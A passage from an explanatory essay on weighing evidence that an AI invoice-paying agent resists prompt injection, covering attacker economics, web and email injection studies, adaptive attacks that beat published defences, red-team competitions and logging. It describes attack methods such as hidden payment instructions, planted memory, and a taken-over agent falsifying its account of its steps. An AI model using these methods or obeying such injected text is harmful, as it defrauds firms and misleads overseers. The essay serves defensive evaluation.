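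Someone also has to think of the right property to prove. Böhme gives the example of Android's image-cropping tool, which Google introduced in 2018. In 2023 researchers discovered that the tool only marked part of the picture as cropped and left the data in the file, so people who thought they had cut out a credit card number may have shared it. It seems obvious only in hindsight that cropping should delete the data. Böhme recommends treating every security method as provisional and repeatedly looking for an attack that beats it, then fixing both the system and the method that missed the attack.

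### The invoice agent's claim, rewritten

A slide in *Science of Security Historical Perspective* gives a general form for a limited claim: "Defense class D enforces policy class P despite attacks from class A." For an agent that faces determined people over time, it also needs a limit on the attacker's effort and a period. Instead of "the agent is secure", the finance director could consider this:

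> An outsider who can only email the accounts-payable inbox, and who spends at most ten working days and 500 emails on the attack, will not get the agent to pay an account that the supplier has not confirmed by telephone. This claim covers 1 January to 30 June 2027, with the agent's present model and tools and a $50,000 limit.

The firm should base the effort limit on what an attacker could gain. If ten days of skilled work cost $10,000, an attacker would lose money on a single $5,000 payment but make a large profit on one of nearly $50,000. A claim that was adequate for the old payment limit may therefore be too weak for the new one. The telephone check matters because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

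One payment to an unconfirmed account would refute the claim if the firm traced it to an attack within these limits. Failed attacks within the limits would support the claim. A theft through a tampered add-on wouldn't refute it, but the firm would still lose the money, so it would need a separate claim about add-ons. It would also need one about confidential documents.

The claim also depends on the agent being intact on 1 January. If the instruction from the ninth month is still in its memory, the agent could send the payment for the first invoice over $20,000 to the thief without anyone attacking it in 2027. The firm therefore also needs a claim about the present, such as "on 1 January the agent's memory contains no payment instruction that staff did not approve". Someone can test that by reading the memory that day.

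The director already has twelve months of correct payments. How much they support the claim about email attacks depends on whether anyone sent the agent hidden instructions during those months, which a list of correctly paid invoices doesn't show.

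## Never attacked: why time in service is the wrong measure

The invoice agent's record is evidence that it rarely makes honest mistakes, because every invoice gave it a chance to make one. Suppose it paid 10,000 invoices last year without a mistake, and that it has the same chance *p* of making a mistake on each invoice. The probability of a year without mistakes is then (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000, which is below 5% if *p* is more than about 3 in 10,000. The finance director can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is lower than that.

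The agent could have obeyed a hidden instruction in those invoices only if someone had put one there. The more work an agent does, the more it is tested for accidental faults, but it may face no more attacks in ten years without an incident than in one.

### Counting effort instead of hours

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, asked how much of the mathematics of reliability could be applied to security. The official ratings of the time reflected which safeguards a system's developers had built in. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure how well the system resists attack in use.

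They point out that calendar time can be the wrong unit even for reliability. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so engineers may prefer to state the probability that it fails when needed. Ten years in which it never had to act don't count as ten years of evidence that it works.

For deliberate attacks, they propose measuring attackers' effort instead of time. Effort includes money, hours, skill and preparation elsewhere, such as practising on a separate copy of the system. Someone planning to attack the invoice agent could rent the same model and rehearse for a month before sending the firm a single email, and the firm would see no sign of an attack during that month.

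Let *E* be the effort it takes to cause the next breach. The security function *R*(*e*) is the probability that *E* is greater than *e*, or in other words that the system survives an attack costing *e*. In the simplest case, each extra hour of attack is as likely to succeed as the last, and

*R*(*e*) = exp(−λ*e*),

where λ is the rate of breaches per hour of effort. If attackers have spent 300 hours on the agent without success, any λ above 1 in 100 would have made that outcome less than 5% probable. If they have spent no time on it, *R*(0) is 1 whatever λ is. The record then fits a hopeless agent as well as an excellent one, however many years it covers.

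An owner usually wants a forecast in years, which requires one model of how breaches depend on attackers' effort and another of how that effort builds up over time. Littlewood and colleagues worked only on the first. They thought that data for the second would be hard to get and depend heavily on the application and its surroundings.

The constant rate is also doubtful. An attacker who tries the most promising ideas first becomes less likely to succeed with each failure. But an attacker also learns from failures. Someone who has ruled out half of the possible passwords is closer to finding the right one, and could sell the list to another attacker. Littlewood and colleagues thought these two tendencies might roughly cancel out. They found a constant rate most plausible for an owner who faces many attackers, one after another, each making only a small effort. They also asked whether *R*(*e*)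 must eventually fall to zero, since some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

Adding up the effort of different attackers raises another problem. If λ is constant and attackers work independently, 500 people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends 500 hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption naive. The 500 may all try the same trick, while the one who keeps learning may invent an attack that nobody anticipated.

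Some attacks barely fit the scheme. A bribe works or fails at once, depending largely on its size. With a backdoor, the attacker does nearly all the work before the system goes into service, and triggering it later takes almost no effort. Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating this risk separately, by estimating the probability that the system contains no malicious flaws of this kind.

They proposed answering some of these questions by letting "tame" attackers loose on a chosen system and recording effort and reward through instruments and interviews. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) describes a pilot experiment to test whether collecting such data was feasible. *Towards operational measures of computer security: Experimentation and modelling* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on measuring effort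 and reward.

In 1997 Jonsson and Olovsson used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attacker's work into three phases: learning, trying standard methods, and inventing new methods once the standard ones run out. They expected few breaches in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which is familiar from reliability engineering and implies a constant rate. A constant rate may therefore describe people trying known attacks fairly well, but that doesn't justify using it to predict how an agent will fare against someone who invents new ones.

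### Why attackers leave most weak systems alone

An agent can be easy to take over and still never be attacked. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users come to no harm even though many neglect basic precautions. In one survey, 20% of respondents had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password.

Their answer is that a mass attack has to pay on average. In slightly simplified notation, an attacker who goes after *n* people makes a profit only if

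(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) > *C*.

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the attack works on the first person and *G*₁ is what the attacker gains if it does. The bank or other service stops the fraud with probability *s*, and *C* is the cost of attacking all *n* people.

Attacking bank accounts that use the owner's dog's name as the password can earn very little, even if each account holds $100. Suppose that only 1% of customers use their dog's name, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each earns an average of $1 for every million people attacked.

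The careless customer escapes because most other customers are not careless in the same way, and the attacker can't identify the exceptions without carrying out the whole attack. Security people often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley accept this when one attacker concentrates on one victim, but not when many attackers face many users.

Attackers also ignore methods that work if there is an easier one. Florêncio and Herley mention an elegant way to use a stolen European chip card without knowing its PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked this protection. Criminals who can already persuade a clerk to pay a fake invoice may have just as little reason to learn how to fool an agent.

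The USENIX magazine ;login: (2018) reports that a few software vulnerabilities likewise carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most others. It adds that the data generally concern untargeted attacks, in which criminals use a fixed set of tools against internet users as a whole.

Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* defines targeted attacks as those that require work on each victim. It argues that they pay only if the victims are worth more than average and the attacker can see which ones they are. The paper compares 386 attacks made by hand with 350 million spam emails, which earned $2,800 in total, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. To bring in as much money, each handmade attack would have to earn $7.25.

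### How often agents meet injections

To estimate the invoice agent's exposure, the firm needs to know how often criminals send hidden instructions to agents like it. The 2026 field reports cover web pages, links in emails and one security company's detections, and their figures differ widely.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and other harmless text. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Many were nuisances, such as requests for random numbers, and thousands were attempts by website owners to protect their content or expose bots. Only 13 injections, on ten pages, tried to steal information,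 even when data from two other internet scans were included.

An agent that opened 10,000 of these pages at random would have a 7.7% chance of encountering some kind of injection, but less than a 0.01% chance of encountering one designed to steal information. But real agents don't browse at random, and the affected Common Crawl pages were on only 285 hosts, so one agent could encounter dozens of injections and another none.

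Most of these injections also seem too weak to count towards exposure, which includes only attacks that would succeed against an insecure agent. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of 100 injections, small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of runs and closed-source commercial models in 0.6%. But their search missed pages behind logins and could miss disguised or non-English instructions, so they describe their count as a lower bound. It also didn't cover email, which makes up most of what the invoice agent reads.

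Google published a similar study in April 2026. Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to sort the matches. It gave no totals, but reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and the search could miss injections with unusual wording.

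In February 2026 Microsoft published evidence closer to the case of the firm's inbox, a 60-day review of links in emails that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. It found 50 different prompts in which 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, tried to make the assistant remember them as trusted sources or recommend their products. Microsoft didn't report how many links or emails it had reviewed, so there is no way to calculate a rate. A review of links would also miss instructions hidden in the message itself, like those in the fake-invoice campaign of October 2026.

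The highest figure comes from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's own detections. In May 2026, the company detected long malicious inputs in nearly 1% of observed prompts, and these detections had risen roughly fivefold since March. Check Point Research interprets the rise as a sign of more indirect injection, since agents take in long documents and web pages, but an input's length is only a rough guide to where an attack came from. The figure also leaves out attacks that the detector missed, and a detection doesn't show that the attack would have worked.

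A rate of 1% is more than 1,000 times the rate on web pages, and neither rate is for emailed invoices. Suppose the invoice agent reads 20,000 emails a year and monitoring would reveal 95% of takeovers. If one email in a million carries an injection that would beat an insecure agent, the agent's exposure is 2%, and a clean year would favour "secure" by a factor of 1.02. At one in 100,000, the exposure is 18% and the factor is 1.2. At one in 10,000, the exposure is 86% and the factor is 5.6.

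The lower rates seem more likely, because both web studies found few serious attempts at theft. But an average can be badly wrong for a particular firm. *Who is targeted by email based phishing and malware* found that the odds of receiving such emails were more than five times higher for people whose details had leaked in a data breach. If criminals have the accounts-payable address from an old leak, the firm's exposure could be well above average.

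### A higher limit attracts more effort

Suppose skilled attackers succeed against the invoice agent once every 100 hours, on average. At the earlier price of $10,000 for ten working days, or $125 an hour, a successful attack costs $12,500. A thief who gets a single payment loses at least $7,500 under the $5,000 limit, but can make a profit of almost $37,500 under the $50,000 limit.

A thief who understood these numbers would have left the agent alone last year but would attack it next year. Suppose curious amateurs put in the equivalent of five skilled hours last year, which the agent had a 95% chance of surviving. Only the agent's payment limit has changed since then, but if the new limit attracts 200 hours of skilled attack next year, the agent's chance of surviving is about 14%.

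The calculation assumes that the thief gets only one payment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that once an attacker has found a weakness, many more breaches may follow with little extra effort. Three payments of $4,900 come to $14,700, enough to make the attack profitable even under the old limit. A cap on each payment therefore deters attackers less than a cap on the total the agent can pay in a week.

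Raising one firm's limit has little effect on the average return from a mass campaign. That return grows as many firms give their agents more authority, which could happen even if the finance director does nothing. An attacker targeting this firm cares about its limit, but has to know about it. If the vendor advertises in a case study that the agent pays $50,000 invoices without supervision, attackers can read that. Keeping the limit secret would reduce the risk, but next year's clean record would then be weaker evidence of security, because attackers might not have known what the agent could pay.

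Attacks may also become cheaper. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. If language models greatly reduce that cost, programs with only a few thousand users become worth attacking. Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and criminals are automating their work.

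Even as evidence of reliability, the old record doesn't fully cover the new job. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a reliability figure applies only to a particular system in a particular environment. All invoices above $5,000 went to a member of staff, so the agent has no record of paying them. These larger invoices may be more complicated than small ones, with staged payments or disputed items, and the agent could make more mistakes on them.

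### What logged attempts add

A log of attempted attacks can replace some of the guesswork about exposure. Suppose the firm searches last year's mail and finds that 40 emails with hidden payment instructions reached the agent, which obeyed none of them. The firm then knows that someone attacked the agent and that it resisted at least those emails. If a filter had removed the emails before they reached the agent, they would show only that criminals were interested in the firm.

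Forty emails may be far fewer than 40 separate tests. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common template appeared 3,504 times. Copying a template takes almost no effort, so if an agent has resisted it once, resisting it again is little further evidence that the agent is secure. The firm should count the different methods in its log and note how much work each one seems to have taken.

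Alerts can also be false. More than half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were not injections. Someone has to read the suspicious emails before treating them as evidence that the agent was under attack.

The attacks a firm recognises will tend to be crude. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% tried to replace the agent's task outright, though that figure partly reflects the phrases they searched for. A similar search could easily miss a plausible message like the meeting follow-up that worked on ChatGPT half the time. If a firm logs 40 crude attempts and misses two subtle ones, it knows that its agent was exposed to the crude method but can't tell whether it was exposed to the subtle one.

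Keeping old mail helps, because the firm can search it again when researchers describe a new kind of attack. Khodayari and colleagues did something similar with archived web pages. They found copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those pages already contained an injection then.

A failed theft can still make the next attack easier. Check Point Research reviewed attacks from late 2025 and found that the most common goal was to extract the system prompt, the owner's standing instructions to the model. Those instructions can reveal the agent's tools and rules. If the invoice agent disclosed its payment rules but refused to send money, its record would still show no fraudulent payments, but the attacker would know how to write a more convincing invoice.

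An empty log could mean that nobody attacked or that the detector missed every attempt. The firm can test the detector by sending known injections through the inbox, but that won't show whether the detector would notice an attack that nobody has described yet.

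## Attacked and held: what surviving deliberate tests shows

The firm can pay people to attack its invoice agent instead of waiting for criminals to do so. It then knows that attacks took place, which can raise exposure, *a*, almost to 1. Detection usually improves too, because the testers know what they wanted the agent to do and can check whether it did. With detection at 0.95, a clean result then favours "secure" by a factor of 20, compared with 1.05 for a quiet year with 5% exposure.

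The factor of 20 covers only the kinds of attack that the testers used. If they sent 200 emails with hidden payment instructions, they learned nothing about tampered add-ons. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a useful penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) as one that finds out whether an adversary with particular abilities and access can achieve particular goals. It also recommends that testers judge an AI system by its behaviour. In its example, an attacker plants text that leads a security assistant to downgrade a serious alert. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or altered a database, so a tester who checked only for those things would report that the system had held.

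A test can also fail to show whether the firm's own agent is intact. If the testers use a fresh copy, the copy won't contain the instruction that an attacker planted in the working agent's memory in the ninth month. The copy could resist every attack even though an invoice over $20,000 would still trigger the planted instruction in the original.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

An attack counts towards exposure only if it would have beaten an insecure agent. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise says that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Yet many tests use a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead designs or adjusts the method to beat the particular defence.

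Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its maker's rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues later published the paper at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

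Their automated attacks came from a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to propose better ones. One of the twelve defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model keeps following it. Fixed attacks on a standard set of agent tasks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One winning attack presented the harmful steps as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the attack is presented as part of the request.

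Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, something in the outside text must have prompted them, and MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. Given that information, it soon produced text that told any system doing a summary to ignore the harmful instructions, and its success rate rose to 95%.

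Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every test.

These results show that passing a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence is sound. If nine in ten breakable defences pass, a pass raises the odds that a defence is sound by a factor of only 1.1. The results are much less informative about what an attack costs, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, let them see how confident a filter was that it had found an injection. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, but the finance director also needs to know whether a thief could afford to make it fail.

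*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured what attackers gain from repeated attempts. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attacked and defended in every combination across 21 scenarios, five times each, for 945 contests. The attacking model had up to 15 attempts and could see how the defender had answered the earlier ones. The defender started afresh on each attempt, as an agent might when it opens a new email.

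Attackers won 0–1% of contests on the first attempt, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, they won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising at the last attempt. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a slightly higher range of 8.3–19.0%.

Some of that increase comes from having more attempts. A constant success rate of about 0.55% per attempt would also give 7.9% over 15 attempts. It would produce fewer than two first-attempt wins in the 315 contests against Opus, so it isn't surprising that there were none. A separate experiment on three scenarios is better evidence of learning. Attackers with 15 attempts each won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't.

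A thief would get less feedback from the invoice agent, perhaps only an automatic reply or a payment that never arrives, but could make up for that by practising attacks on a rented copy of the model.

### A month of attacks for prize money

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, a public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security firm Gray Swan hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, a shopping assistant knew that its user was 14, and attackers tried to get it to buy the user a gun. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

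More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved every type of violation the organisers had set as a target. Attacks planted in outside material, the kind the invoice agent mostly faces, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) made planted attacks the subject of a later competition.

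The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Models broke the rules in 20–60% of jobs with one attack per job, and most broke them in nearly all jobs with ten. These rates are closer to the chances of a criminal who has bought a collection of proven attacks than to those of a beginner, because the organisers had picked attacks that already worked on some model.

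Later models do far better on this collection. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, single attempts against its Mythos Preview model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate was near zero even at 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that a new benchmark has replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. Those scores could mean that the models had become hard to attack in general, or only in the ways people tried in early 2025. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the competition, Zou (2025) warned that fixed tests create a false sense of security, but said that some recent models were making "incredible progress".

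The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and single attempts against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose the firm's testers make 1,000 attempts on the invoice agent and none succeeds. As with the 10,000 invoices paid without a mistake, we can calculate an upper bound. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and lower for any larger *p*, so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

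An agent can withstand 1,000 test attacks and still be likely to fail within the next 1,000. If each attack has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, the agent has a 5% chance of withstanding all 1,000 tests. A thief who then makes 1,000 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

That is pessimistic, since 0.3% is an upper bound and not the best estimate. If the director initially thought every value of *p* equally likely, the chance of at least one success would be 50% in the next 1,000 attempts, 33% in the next 500, and about 1% in the next ten. A clean test is therefore most reassuring about attackers who will make far fewer attempts than the testers did.

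The claim drafted for the director allowed an attacker 500 emails. Suppose the firm wants to show, with 95% confidence, that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate per email would have to be below about 0.01%, and to establish that, the testers would need to make roughly 29,200 attempts and have every one fail.

The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, but that result looks less conclusive on this basis. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% per scenario. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 similar scenarios would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

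### Why the attempts aren't independent

If attempts were independent, we could predict the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one. We can check this against published results for four of Anthropic's models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two newest models from TechFeed.

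| Model and test | First attempt | Within several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
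| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The real rates are lower than the predictions, especially after many attempts. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 47% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is then 4.7% on the first attempt, and it can't rise above 10% however many times the attacker tries. If the invoice agent's job resembles the weak scenario, a thief will probably succeed within two emails.

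Weaknesses do vary this much. In a follow-up by Jain and colleagues with 60 contests per defender, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a password 38 times but Gemini only 12 times. In another scenario, the model had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and attackers forged evidence such as improved reviewer scores. That worked 47 times against Gemini and never against Opus. Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment but often worked through a graphical interface.

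A thief targeting the invoice agent would pretend that someone had approved a payment, which is closer to the forged scores than to the password. The director should therefore ask for results on forged approvals instead of an average over 21 or 28 scenarios.

Learning has the opposite effect, making an attacker more successful than independence predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief's first email has a 0.1% chance of working, and that the thief learns enough from each failure to double the chance for the next one. If the chance stayed at 0.1%, at least one of ten emails would work about 1% of the time. With doubling, that rises to 72%. A test in which 1,000 strangers each send one email could easily miss the effect of learning, because nobody makes a second attempt.

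Adding more fixed attempts doesn't solve the problem. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, made roughly 50,000 attempts on each of several leading models with ready-made jailbreak templates, such as encoded text and role-play. At most 0.2% worked. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two rewrites. These were jailbreaks, not injections, but the same lesson applies to testing for injections.

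A better test of the invoice agent would give each tester the details of its defences and weeks to work on it, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The firm should also use several kinds of attacker. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7–2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many contests.

### Agents that don't understand the attack

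An agent can survive a test because it isn't competent enough to do what the attacker wants. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the invoice agent to log in to the supplier portal, replace a supplier's bank details and then release the payment. A weak agent might start to obey, get lost in the portal and give up. Its record would show no theft, the same as the record of an agent that recognised the instruction and refused it.

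*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) calls the weak agent's behaviour "Safe_by_incompetence" and warns against treating it as robust security. This is one of four classes into which the paper's software sorts an agent's behaviour after reading the full trace of a task, including the plan, the tool calls and the results. The other three are "Safe_Correct", where the agent recognised the malicious request and refused; "Unsafe_Compliance", where it understood the request and carried it out; and "Partial_success", where it completed part of the legitimate task but also did something undesirable.

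Safety that depends on incompetence may disappear when the firm installs a better model, which could find its way around the portal and complete the theft. But greater capability doesn't always make an agent easier to attack, because it may also help the agent recognise a trick. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little consistent relation between how capable models were and how well they resisted attack. An agent that passed the test only because it was incompetent could become more or less secure after an upgrade, and the firm can't tell which from the old result.

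The firm can check for this by giving the agent the same task as a legitimate order. If the agent can't change a test supplier's bank details when an authorised member of staff asks, its failure to do so for an attacker is no evidence of resistance. If it can, the failed attack is stronger evidence. The firm should also check that the agent still does its ordinary work, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every attack test. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in 2026 in which entrants designed defences for a single model. The median team's agent still gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first try.

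AgentAudit's four classes don't cover every case. For example, if the firm's mail software deletes invisible text before the agent's model reads the email, the agent neither refuses the malicious request nor fails at its task. Nag and colleagues also chose their judge from the five language models they were evaluating. In a more important test, a person should read the traces.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

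The best argument for testing is that it can estimate how much a successful attack would cost. If that is more than a thief could steal, a firm doesn't need an agent that nobody could ever beat.

Suppose the firm offers $50,000 to the first person who gets a test copy of its agent to pay an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed. Skilled people spend 3,000 hours trying, and nobody claims the reward. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3 divided by 3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. At the earlier price of $125 an hour, a successful attack would cost a thief at least $125,000 on average, more than a single $50,000 payment would bring in.

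The same calculation shows how much testing is enough. An attack costs more than $50,000 on average if it takes more than 400 hours, and testers would have to try for about 1,200 hours without success to establish that it takes that long. The failed testing has to be worth three times what a thief could gain, so if the agent could pay a thief $100,000 before anyone noticed, the firm would need 2,400 hours of it. A cap on the agent's total payments therefore reduces both the cost of testing the agent and the incentive to attack it.

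Prizes can buy a lot of effort. In the 2025 competition, the organisers paid less than ten cents per attempt and less than $3 per successful attack, so those agents weren't expensive to beat. Participants may have valued the fun or the reputation more than the money, so the prize is a poor measure of how much work they did.

For that reason, the firm should record who took part and for how long. Suppose skilled people who looked for a flaw in an insecure agent would have a 90% chance of finding one, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone looked. An unclaimed reward then raises the odds that the agent is secure by a factor of about 1.4. If the firm knows that they looked, the factor is 10.

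Someone also has to judge whether an attack succeeded. When a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disputed it. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only public information. The invoice test is easier to judge because the agent either paid the wrong account or didn't.

### When the firm changes the model

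The reward applies to the agent that people tested, and agents change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor on 9 November. A three-month reward scheme that began with the first release would still have been running when Fable 5.1 stopped being the latest version.

Newer versions aren't always harder to attack. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's coding tests. OpenAI's score for resistance to known attacks fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. A model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Although Fable 5.1 set a company record on the external injection benchmark, Anthropic found that the underlying model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims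 of authorisation, which an invoice agent should treat with suspicion.

The software around the model matters too. Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 reflected its product setup, in which an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer when a safety filter blocks a request. A firm that builds its own agent without this fallback isn't using the system Anthropic tested.

The firm could save its old attacks and run them on each new model, but a pass would be weak evidence of security. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks against the model they had beaten, and 67% worked again. Only 12% worked against the other two models, although attackers had beaten both by other means. Surviving one borrowed sequence therefore raises the odds that a model is secure by a factor of only about 1.1. A failure would be much more informative, so replaying old attacks is worth doing as a quick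 check before new testing.

### When the best attackers stay away

A criminal with a working attack may have no reason to claim the reward. If the same vendor's agent pays invoices at 200 firms, an attack that takes $50,000 from each is worth $10 million, and claiming the $50,000 reward would give the vendor a chance to fix the flaw. The unclaimed reward is therefore evidence that people willing to reveal an attack could not find one, but not that criminals lack one.

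Honest testers and criminals can still find some of the same flaws. If a flaw takes a skilled person 20 hours to find, 3,000 hours of honest work will almost certainly uncover it, whether or not criminals take part. The reward is weaker evidence about flaws that require rare knowledge or a method honest testers wouldn't use. Jain and colleagues point out a similar gap in automated testing, where the attacking model may refuse to write some attacks.

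Test rules can also exclude the most realistic attack. A thief might break into a real supplier's mailbox and add hidden instructions to an existing conversation about a real invoice. The firm can't invite strangers to do that to its suppliers, but it can create a fictitious supplier with a year of ordinary correspondence and give testers the password to its mailbox. Testers could then try an attack that most of them could never legally attempt on a real supplier. The result applies to real work only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

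## Taken over, with the harm unseen: what the record leaves out

Suppose an attacker took over the invoice agent last spring, and it has been copying the firm's contracts to a competitor ever since. Whether the firm would know by now depends on which parts of the record its staff read, because the agent's model writes some of them, and an attacker who controls the agent can decide what goes into those.

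### Four layers of a record

| Layer | Who writes it | What it leaves out | Could a taken-over agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply | The model | Anything the model doesn't mention | Yes |
| The agent's account of its steps | The model | Steps it omits or misdescribes | Yes |
| Tool-call log | The scaffolding | What happens inside each tool | Yes, if the agent can write to the log file |
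| System-level log | The operating system or a separate monitor | The purpose of an action, and anything on other companies' servers | Only by gaining control of the monitor or its files |

Most people read only the final reply, such as "Paid 14 invoices, nothing needs your attention". The account of the agent's steps contains more, including the model's reasoning. But according to *AgentSpy*, this account is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning, so the firm sees what the agent did but not its reasoning. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adds that the messaging channel and its settings determine which intermediate messages reach the user.

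The scaffolding writes the tool-call log as it carries out each request, so the model can't leave a call out. But an entry can omit much of what the tool did during the call. *Securing Agentic AI* describes an email add-on called postmark-mcp, which worked correctly for fifteen releases until someone added a line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker. It reached hundreds of organisations. The log of an agent using it would have shown an ordinary, successful "send email" each time.

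A system-level log would record the extra connection if the add-on ran on the firm's own machine. AgentSpy's monitor records every program that starts, every file it opens and every host it contacts. In tests with malicious skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task), its general rules caught four of the five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. An attacker who knows the rules will choose the fifth category, so this result doesn't make *d* 0.8.

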